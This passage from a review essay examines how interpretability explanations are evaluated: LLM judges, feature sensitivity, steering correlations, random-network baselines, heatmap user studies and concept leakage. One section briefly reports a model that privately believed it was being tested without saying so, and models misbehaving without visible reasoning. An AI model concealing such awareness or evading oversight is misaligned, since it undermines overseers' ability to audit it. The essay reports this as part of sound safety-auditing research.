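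That is about as much as anyone could ask of a judge of plausibility. But the two researchers were specialists, and they didn't have to use the interpretations for anything. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to people as judges of correctness also applies here, since an interpretation can be plausible and wrong. The choice of judge seems to matter too. When Liu and colleagues had a second language model rescore interpretations from a larger set of 250 features, the two models agreed on only 80.4% of the decisions to pass a connection.

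Such questions are typical of the field. Feldhus and Kopf list seven studies in which people judged whether descriptions of a model's parts were correct, readable, plausible or faithful, which of several descriptions they preferred, or whether a part had one meaning or several. The list includes no test of whether people could predict the model's output afterwards.

### Features that ignore texts they should respond to

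A description can fit every text that activates a feature and still mislead its reader. Someone who learns that a feature responds to harmful requests will expect it to respond to all or nearly all of them. The usual score barely tests that expectation, because the texts that don't activate the feature are usually unrelated to the description. In the invented example, only the ring of stones fits the description without activating the feature.

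Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested it directly. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They left out any description, so that a bad description couldn't be to blame for the result. The feature's sensitivity is then

sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (new texts written)

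Their main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they examined, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 that had failed to activate a high-scoring feature, unlabeled and mixed with other texts. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature, so the fault was mostly in the features.

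About 6% of the high-scoring features had this problem, so high-scoring features usually did respond to most similar texts. The true share could be higher, because the team kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out features that activated too rarely and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, and they acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. The judge also underrated features, as many with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores looked perfectly interpretable when the team read their examples.

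One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" and "small" because those words have their own features. In their results, the standard interpretability score barely reflects absorption. Two autoencoder designs had the same average score, 0.931, although the first had an absorption rate of 0.191 and the second 0.036. Anyone relying on the descriptions would run into exceptions much more often with the first design.

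### Interpretability scores and steering

Researchers also use features to steer a model. They add a feature's direction to the model's internal values while it generates text. Amplifying a feature for cakes, for example, should make the model write about cakes. If automated scores identify features that researchers understand, one might expect high-scoring features to be easier to steer with.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the two in 90 autoencoders trained on three language models. A judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

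steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for instance, have a harmonic mean of 1.5. One low rating pulls the mean down sharply, so a model that ignores the instruction scores low even if it mentions cake in every sentence.

They then compared every autoencoder with every other. A pair agrees if the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better, and

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

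The correlation between interpretability and steering was τ = 0.298. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and there was no clear relationship among the least sparse. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word. Steering with these features worked much better, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

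Liu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They examined 215 features for which they had good descriptions of both the activating texts and the effect on the output. For 70.7% of these features, the two descriptions had different meanings. The link between them was usually sensible, such as tourism and the names of destinations, but one feature responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The usual interpretability score tests only the description of what activates a feature, so it reveals little about what the feature does. The 70.7% figure is rough, because the two researchers who rated the interpretations agreed on how to classify the link in only 70% of cases.

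A person might understand a feature that is no use for steering, and language models produced both scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The result still counts against treating a high interpretability score as a sign that a feature will be useful, which is how people often justify the search for interpretable features.

### Scores on random networks

 Researchers can also test descriptions of features as they test heatmaps, by replacing the model's trained parameters with random numbers.

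In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the check on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random parameters, then used a language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder. The judge was given texts with certain words marked and had to decide whether those words had activated the feature.

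In many settings, the judge did about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The judge did little better than chance in a control condition where each word entered the network as new random numbers every time it appeared, so the test wasn't simply too easy.

Most of the random networks' features, though, responded to only one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as you would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. A random network receives the same words as a trained one, so some pattern inside it will occur whenever "round" appears, and "the word round" describes that pattern accurately and is easy to understand.

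The judge was therefore not wrong about these features, but a person could understand every one of them without finding out anything about what the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, but that a high average score is not enough to show it. They recommend reporting the score for a random network alongside the real one. The random network's score provides a baseline, as the group without explanations does in a forward-simulation test, and there is little excuse for leaving it out of papers that report these scores.

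Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a related problem in image models. They left the autoencoder untrained instead of the model, and existing metrics could not reliably tell it from a trained one. Their alternative uses no judge and no user study. It matches features to concepts that people have already labelled in the images, and subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder:

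adjusted score = matching score − matching score of an untrained autoencoder

Researchers make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird's belly changed from solid to striped, and check whether the matching features switch on or off as they should. This test separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. But it covers only the concepts that people have labelled, and a match with a label doesn't show that a person shown the feature would recognise the concept.

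### Simulated users and auditing agents

A language model can also take the place of the user. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should explain themselves in conversation, adjusting to what the user knows as a teacher would. This is difficult to test because each person's replies change the explanation that follows. Kim and colleagues think language models can stand in for the user "to some extent", but they still consider it critical to measure results on a real task, such as whether people debug a model faster.

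They say that even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project may prefer to learn in different ways, some from pictures and others from text. A simulated user that represents the average of these experts could therefore favour an explanation that suits few of them.

Other researchers give a language model an explanation and have it predict what another model will do. *ALMANACS* automates forward simulation this way. Averaged over all topics, the predictor did no better with any of the explanation methods tested than it did without an explanation. The test was done in 2023, and today's models might make better use of the same explanations.

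Newer explanation methods include a language model as the reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal values in words, and a second to rebuild the values from those words alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward text that people can follow or that is faithful to the model. The text is still readable and, by the team's measures, becomes more informative during training.

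Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are useful by giving them to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the descriptions did better than those using baseline methods. This is stronger evidence than a plausibility rating, because the agents had to accomplish something with the explanations.

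The best argument for using a language model as the reader may be that AI agents are sometimes the real users of explanations. If a company has agents audit its models, testing explanations on those agents is no longer a substitute for testing on people. The argument weakens once a person has to check the audit or decide whether to release the model, because that person also needs to understand the findings.

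Anthropic has already used such descriptions to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions helped researchers find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team describes a shift towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

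### Explanations for judges and explanations for people

A language model judge may be able to use explanations that people can't. It can read thousands of feature descriptions at a time, and it would have no trouble with an explanation spread across forty features, the kind that Selbæk and Hammer thought useless to a practitioner. In a natural language autoencoder, the model that rebuilds the internal values starts out as a copy of the model under study, so it might get information from phrasing that means nothing to a human reader.

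A patient or a loan applicant might also need a definition, a picture or a worked example to understand an explanation, whereas a judge trained on a great deal of text about medicine and machine learning needs no definitions. An explanation that doesn't improve the judge's predictions could still help a person who started out knowing less.

Agreement between language model judges and people on labels or plausibility can't show how much the differences between them matter. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same explanations, test both on the same prediction task with and without those explanations, and check whether the explanations that help the model most also help people most.

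## Do more correct explanations produce more understanding?

Several teams have checked whether people learn more from heatmaps with better correctness scores, and most found little or no connection. But they compared existing heatmap methods, which differ in many ways besides correctness. Baer and colleagues varied correctness alone and found a connection, though only over part of the correctness range.

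### Three tasks and six heatmap methods

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked each of 1,150 people online to learn how one of three image models chose between two labels. They analysed answers from the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and some very easy test questions.

In one task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves. The team had trained it on a biased set of photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this. In another task, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The last task used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses, and the aim was to understand the classifier's mistakes.

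In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some groups saw heatmaps on the study images, made by one of six methods, and another group saw none. Nobody saw heatmaps on the new images, but people could look back at the study images, which made memory matter less. For the animals, the team chose images so that the model was right half the time, which kept people from predicting its labels well by simply naming the animal. Hase and Bansal took the same precaution against people who simply give the correct label.

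A further group saw a placebo, a control heatmap that highlights whatever stands out in a photograph and ignores the model completely.

Colin and colleagues score a method by comparing people who had its heatmaps with people who had none:

Utility-K = P[ψ_K(x) = f(x)] / P[ψ₀(x) = f(x)]

Here f(x) is the model's label for a new image x, ψ_K(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied K images with heatmaps, and ψ₀(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied the same images without them. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. After studying five husky and wolf images, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the labels and people without heatmaps 55.7%, so Utility-5 is 77.6 / 55.7, or 1.39. After 10 and 15 images, the ratios were 1.29 and 1.34 respectively. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve through these values, and the published scores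 match the average of the values, which is 1.34 here.

Scores in bold are significantly better than having no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
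| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Some heatmaps clearly helped. Averaged over the three rounds, people with Grad-CAM predicted the husky model's outputs correctly about 21 percentage points more often than people without heatmaps. The gains on the leaves look small partly because the score divides accuracy with heatmaps by accuracy without them. People without heatmaps predicted about 75% of the leaf labels correctly, so the highest possible score was 1.33.

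On the foxes, no method's group did better than the group without heatmaps, and the differences among all the groups were small enough to be due to chance. With about 30 people per group, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests a large one.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control heatmap that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, repeats the finding. But on the leaves, people who saw the control heatmap did slightly better than those who saw nothing. It is safer to conclude that the control didn't help, so the gains on huskies and leaves came from what the real heatmaps showed.

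### How correctness scores related to usefulness

Colin and colleagues then scored all six methods with the deletion test. Scores were no worse on the foxes, where no heatmap helped. They should have been worse if people fail to learn from heatmaps because the heatmaps misdescribe the model. On the huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Insertion and a third measure of correctness did not predict usefulness any better.

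The team describes the relationship as weak and possibly negative, and warns that pursuing correctness may make explanations less useful. Their data support little more than "weak", because each task has only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. It is good evidence against the simpler belief that the heatmap with the best deletion score will be the most useful.

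The usefulness of a method also changed with the task. Saliency was among the worst methods on huskies and among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that it suits fine details, such as the veins of a leaf, but shows a broad patch of snow as scattered specks that are hard to recognize as one thing. Grad-CAM produces broad patches and did best where the model relied on the background. If this is right, a score that ignores the task could not correctly rank methods by how useful they are to people.

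Another possible reason why heatmaps failed on the foxes was visual complexity, estimated from each heatmap's compressed file size. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the huskies, but the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain the failure.

Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used, but not what it detected there. Learning that a model uses a fox's ears doesn't tell anyone whether pointed or round ears lead it to answer "fox". This matters most when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. A program that estimates how similar two image patches look to people gave scores of 0.38 to 0.41 for the fox patches and 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), heatmaps helped participants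 notice some features that the model responds to but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images, which is consistent with this explanation.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. One of their results counts against a sharp cut-off, because people still learned from Integrated Gradients on the leaves, where it scored 0.411 for similarity, slightly higher than any method scored on the foxes. But the general idea is plausible, and it would mean that a heatmap could be entirely correct and still leave out what people need to know.

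### Other comparisons of metrics with people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people catch a model's errors. In the study, 320 members of the public looked at a photograph, the model's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. On ImageNet photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time without a heatmap, 72.6% with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and 72.1% with a heatmap from a program that finds the main object and ignores the classifier. People shown three similar photographs from the training data were right 76.1% of the time, more often than with any heatmap.

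The team also checked whether people did better on photographs whose heatmaps overlapped more with a box drawn around the object, as measured by the pointing game and two other metrics. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For the other combinations of method and dataset, correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often gave the right answer when the heatmap missed the object altogether, presumably because they could see for themselves what was in the picture.

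Two features of this analysis make a low correlation likely even if well-placed heatmaps do help people. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of heatmap, so the accuracy for a single photograph is mostly noise. The analysis also used only photographs that the model had labelled correctly, because the box belongs to the true label. The right answer was therefore always "yes", so the correlation can show whether a well-placed heatmap makes people accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them reject a wrong one.

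*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) compared how well 62 people and a model could identify happy and angry faces in partly hidden photographs. Each photograph showed only the pixels that a heatmap method ranked highest, starting with 5% of the pixels and increasing in steps to 60%. People did best with the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, next best with LRP and worst with a plain gradient, and this order was stable. The model's accuracy on the same images gave no consistent order.

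The result shows that the pixels useful to a model can differ from those useful to a person. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because nobody had to learn anything about the model. Guided backpropagation tends to pick out edges, and a face in outline is easy to recognise, so a method could do well here by producing clear outlines.

A more recent study came closer to testing understanding. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME to 166 graduates in information technology. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants estimated how often the model was right and predicted which of six new photographs it would label correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 points with Grad-CAM, about 20 with guided backpropagation and about 21 with LIME. All three groups made wrong predictions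 for 37% to 40% of the new photographs, while guessing would be wrong for about 50%.

Guided backpropagation nevertheless scored best on four of the seven metrics. Its deletion score was 0.069, far better than Grad-CAM's 0.127, although Grad-CAM was better on insertion. LIME's deletion score of 0.128 was almost identical to Grad-CAM's, but LIME's users did worst. Anyone choosing by deletion score would have picked guided backpropagation and had no reason to prefer Grad-CAM to LIME.

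Kares and colleagues also analyzed each group separately, which avoids comparing methods. Among people using guided backpropagation, estimates of the model's performance tended to be more accurate when explanations had better deletion scores, but less accurate when they had better scores on monotonicity, another measure of correctness. With only 12 kinds of object, either pattern might reflect something else about the objects, such as how often the model gets them right.

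### Why comparing methods cannot settle the question

The studies all found that published correctness scores poorly predict which heatmap will help people most, but they can't show that correctness doesn't matter to people.

One reason is that heatmaps from different methods look different. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured patches, LIME cuts out whole sections of the image, and guided backpropagation looks like a line drawing. Kares and colleagues also displayed them in the customary ways, with the photograph clearly visible behind Grad-CAM, faint behind LIME and absent behind guided backpropagation. The original photograph appeared above each heatmap, but Grad-CAM's users had less work matching the two. A hard-to-read picture could easily harm users' performance more than a correct explanation improves it. In that case, correctness might help people a good deal and still show no correlation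 with their performance.

Another problem, as Baer and colleagues point out, is that the methods in these studies often had similar correctness scores, and nobody chose them to be far apart. When scores vary little, a study may find little effect on understanding even if correctness matters.

Photographs add another difficulty, because people already know what foxes and wolves look like. If they can do the task by looking at the animal, a bad heatmap will barely hurt their performance. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by balancing the model's right and wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether they already knew each class, and estimated that this knowledge accounted for about 1 to 6% of accuracy. Neither step stops people from using their own ideas about which parts of an animal should matter.

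*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which credits each feature with its average effect on the output as it joins different combinations of the others. The versions differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, reviewed cases such as loans and suspected fraud instead of photographs, and completed 3,735 reviews in total. Every version used the same bar chart format on the same screen, so the explanations looked alike. Correctness and sparsity scores still didn't predict how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt.

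This rules out appearance as the only reason for the weak links, at least for bar charts. But clarity and confidence are feelings about an explanation, and someone may find a false explanation clear. The team also recorded whether decisions were right, but none of the eight versions led to better decisions than having no explanation, so there was no benefit for a correctness score to predict. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also relies on people's ratings. It found that automatic metrics for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output, matched those ratings only weakly, even in combination. The mismatch is therefore not limited to heatmaps, though the evidence for other formats comes from ratings.

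### Setting correctness by hand

To find out whether correctness itself matters, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. Baer and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which people made worse decisions with deliberately wrong explanations than with correct ones. But an AI was helping them decide, so the wrong explanations may have changed how people relied on the AI without making them understand it any less. The experiments also tested only right and wrong explanations, whereas real heatmaps are usually somewhere in between.

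Baer and colleagues built a task in which they knew the correct explanation exactly. People saw a wavy line on a chart and predicted whether an AI would call it Class A or Class B. A program made each line from 200 points by adding two parts:

x = n + f

The part n is a random walk, which moves up or down in small random steps. The part f is zero except along a stretch of 30 points, where it adds a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The stretch could be anywhere on the line. The random walk makes peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily tell which one determined the class without help. They also couldn't use prior knowledge, because the lines didn't represent anything.

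Each explanation was a heatmap over the line. In a fully correct explanation, the coloured region covered the stretch that decided the class. For the other groups, the program slid the region left or right until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Reaching 70% took a shift of about nine points on the 200-point line. The program also added noise and smoothing at every level so that the result looked like a real heatmap. Colour, smoothness and size stayed the same, so a person could not tell whether a heatmap was correct from how it looked.

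Even a perfect heatmap only showed people where to look. They still had to notice that a peak meant one class and a valley meant the other.

Two hundred people with university degrees took part, and each saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each one. Then they made 20 more, with heatmaps but without answers. The table shows the average share of those last 20 predictions that were correct (guessing would give .500) and how many people could name the right rule afterwards.

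| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. People predicted the model less accurately when its explanations were less correct. Compared with 100% correctness, their accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% and 16.5 points lower at 55%, and both drops were statistically significant. No comparison of existing methods had been able to establish that correctness affects how well people predict a model.

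The step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the size that matters. This uncertainty is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues think real methods may plausibly differ by about this much. Accuracy fell a further 8.1 points in the next step, from 85% to 70%, and this loss was significant.

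When the correctness of the explanations dropped from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the data rule out a loss as large as 10 points. Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors do little more harm.

A steady decline that stops near chance is a simpler reading than a threshold and fits the results just as well. At 70% correctness, people were already within about four points of guessing, so the plateau may only mean that scores had little room left to fall. The two steps down to 70% lowered scores by similar amounts, as they would in a steady decline. On either reading, an explanation that is already useless can get worse without affecting anyone. But a threshold would also suggest that people can tolerate small errors, and the experiment gives no good evidence for that.

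Average scores also hide that less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who caught on, while those who would have struggled anyway kept guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, people fell into two clusters, one near guessing and one doing very well, and 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15.

The other 28 people with perfect explanations fell short of 16, so a correct heatmap was not enough for them. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in this group, and 23 across all four groups, described only the heatmap, so some may never have worked out what the colours were for. Better instructions might have helped these people more than any gain in correctness.

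### Predicting well with the wrong rule

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked everyone to describe the pattern that separated the classes. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the peaks and valleys. Twelve of those 14 had also correctly predicted at least 16 lines, so people who could state the rule could generally use it.

Many people predicted lines well without stating the rule. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, nine described a wrong pattern, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain these scores. A guesser has about a 0.6% chance of scoring 16 or more, so 51 guessers would produce fewer than one such score on average.

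These people may have recognised the right shape without being able to describe it, or they may have found a cue that usually goes with the right answer. The experiment doesn't show which. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the knowledge elsewhere, because the real rule would still work on other kinds of lines, but a cue that works on these 20 might not.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recorded such shortcuts by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from a few facts about, for example, a wine. Some students saw bars that showed only how important each fact was. One of them decided that the wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than alcohol, whatever the actual amounts were. When the bars also showed which label each fact favoured, every student who saw them ended up judging which label had more bar on its side.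 That is a sensible way to predict the output, but it amounts to reading the model's answer off the chart, and a student could do it without learning how acidity affects the model's output.

A score on forward simulation therefore depends on what people can see during the test. Colin and colleagues removed the heatmaps, so participants had to apply some knowledge of the model to new images. Baer and colleagues kept the heatmaps, but these gave no hint of the class, which blocked the students' shortcut. People still needed the heatmap to find the right stretch of line, so the test measured how well they could combine an explanation with what they had learned. Neither design proves that someone who predicts the model's output correctly knows the rule.

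Asking people for the rule is a useful second check, but it also has weaknesses. Two readers sorted the answers and at first agreed on 86.5%. A passing mention of "peaks" might count as correct even if the writer understood little. When the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people named the right rule, but nine of them predicted fewer than 16 lines correctly. They may have worked out the rule from many examples despite slightly misplaced heatmaps, which could still have pointed them to the wrong bump on some test lines.

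These results fit Speith and colleagues' view that predicting and explaining are separate abilities. A study that tests only prediction will count some people as understanding a model even though they are wrong about the rule it uses.

### How far the result extends

Baer and colleagues gave up realism for experimental control. They tested only four levels of correctness, so their results don't show what happens at 90% or 95%. They used one artificial task with a simple rule and a short practice session. The AI was simulated, and the program set its answers when it drew each line. They tested only one explanation format, a heatmap over a line chart, and one kind of error.

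The kind of error may matter a great deal. The study's heatmaps had one solid region in slightly the wrong place. When a region slides off a peak, it shows more of one side, and the line beneath may look like a slope, which could suggest a false rule. Real heatmaps go wrong in other ways, such as by scattering specks across the whole image. People might ignore specks more easily than a misplaced region, or the specks might hide the pattern altogether. Every group had some heatmap, so it is unclear whether people at 55% were misled or simply had no useful help.

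The percentages are also hard to apply to existing methods. Correctness here means overlap with a region the researchers chose. A deletion score measures something else, and nobody has worked out what overlap a score of 0.127 or 0.069 corresponds to. A team that improves its deletion score can't tell whether its explanations have gone from 70% to 100% correct, which would help people, or from 55% to 70%, which would make almost no difference.

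Finally, the simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Real models make mistakes for bad reasons, and a correct explanation of a bad reason will look odd to anyone who knows the subject. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation accurately shows it. The closest existing test is the husky task, where the heatmaps highlighted snow and grass instead of the animal, and people who saw the better heatmaps learned to predict the model's mistakes.

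## Does good recovery show that concepts mean what people think?

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people predicted an AI's output well while believing in the wrong rule. Concept bottleneck models raise a similar problem. A model can identify the right species from its concept scores, and do even better once a program corrects them, even when the scores don't measure what their names suggest. Someone who reads "black wings: 0.8" will assume that the score reflects how the wings look in the photograph. Many researchers take good recovery after corrections as evidence for this assumption.

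### How a score can carry extra information

Leakage is information in a model's concept scores beyond what the named concepts express. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and a label y that is 1 if either concept is present:

y = c₁ OR c₂

When c₁ is absent, the label depends entirely on c₂, so a score that expressed only c₁ couldn't determine the label. But the score can be any number from 0 to 1, and everything below 0.5 counts as "absent". Different values below 0.5 can therefore also encode c₂, as in these invented scores.

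| c₁ | c₂ | y | Score for c₁ without leakage | Score for c₁ with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| present | present | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both sets of scores are right about c₁ every time. With leakage, y can be predicted from the c₁ score alone, because y is 0 exactly when that score is 0.1. A person who saw 0.4 would probably take it for mild doubt about c₁. Parisini and colleagues trained models on this task and found the same kind of pattern when training put little weight on the concepts. The spread of scores for c₁ then looked more like the label than like c₁.

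*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training requires each part of the bottleneck to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, one part could encode an entire photograph and still predict its concept.

This also makes corrections ambiguous. If many different scores all mean "black wings" and differ in what else they convey, knowing that the wings are black doesn't tell anyone which score to enter. Koh and colleagues' use of the 5th or 95th percentile is a workaround for this. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty that pulls each score zⱼ towards a fixed value mⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

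penalty = average of (zⱼ − mⱼ)²

A score that also carried information about the species would differ from its fixed value and raise the penalty. The fixed values are then the natural ones to enter when making a correction.

To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted score and the true concept each reveal about the label. They use mutual information, I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and divide by the label's total uncertainty, H(y). For concept i, the concepts-task leakage is

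CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

Suppose each concept in the OR task is present half the time, independently of the other. The label's uncertainty is then 0.81 bits. Knowing c₁ removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of that uncertainty. The leaky score in the table removes all of it, so its leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, while the other score has no leakage. A companion measure applies the same idea to the information one concept's score carries about the other concepts.

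Their medical example shows why this could matter. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. If the cancer has spread, the treatment should change, but none of these concepts covers spread. The model may therefore encode signs of spread in its score for grade, and a doctor who corrects that score would unknowingly erase them.

### Alike until someone corrects them

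Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked almost identical before any corrections. Their intervention score, for which zero is the best result, is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor after a program has corrected every concept.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
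|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tabular data | Concept scores are probabilities | .993 | .990 | 0.000 |
| Artificial tabular data | Concept scores are unbounded | .995 | .991 | 0.301 |
| Images of 3D shapes | More weight on concepts in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Images of 3D shapes | Less weight on concepts in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

A label predictor trained on the true concepts gets every case right on both tasks, so a score of 0.301 means that correcting the whole list lowered a model's accuracy from 99.1% to about 70%. For the worse of the two 3D-shape models, accuracy fell from 100% to about 33%, even though its concepts already counted as correct. The corrections changed only the exact values of the concept scores, which the label predictor had evidently been relying on.

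This is some of the best evidence for running correction tests. Parisini and colleagues also claim that poor recovery has "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity" as a sign of leakage, meaning that poor recovery always indicates leakage but good recovery doesn't rule it out.

The claim about poor recovery is too strong. As Koh and colleagues point out, a label predictor that learned from predicted scores may respond badly to true values because they are unlike its training inputs. How unlike they are depends partly on how a program enters the corrections, which differs between the two tabular models. "Present" has an obvious value when scores are probabilities, but somebody has to choose a number when scores are unbounded. Some of the 0.301 may therefore come from that choice. The 3D-shape models are fairer to compare because both use probabilities and they differ only in the weight on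 concepts.

Recovery can be poor even when there is no leakage. In an extreme case, a concept predictor always answers "absent" when the concept is present and "present" when it is absent. Its answers carry exactly as much information about the label as the concept does, so the leakage formula gives zero. But the label predictor has learned to reverse these answers, so every correction will mislead it. Training on concept labels would prevent such an extreme error, though a label predictor might well learn to compensate for smaller, regular mistakes. Correcting only part of a list can also create contradictions, as happened with the tumour measurements in *TRACE*. Poor recovery is a good reason to suspect leakage, but other causes need ruling out.

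### How researchers validated the leakage score

Parisini and colleagues validated their leakage score mainly by comparing it with the intervention score. On each of eight datasets or versions of datasets, they trained models with different weights on the concepts and correlated the two scores. The correlation ranged from r = .49 on images of skin lesions to .84 on the 3D shapes, with .72 on the birds. An older leakage score had a lower correlation on all eight, from −.06 to .82.

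The evidence for one proxy is therefore its correlation with another, which is convergent evidence in the terms used for teacher ratings. But the leakage score is supposed to improve on recovery by detecting leakage that recovery misses, and any such detections would lower the correlation. A high correlation shows that the leakage score works where recovery already worked, but can't show that it is right in the other cases.

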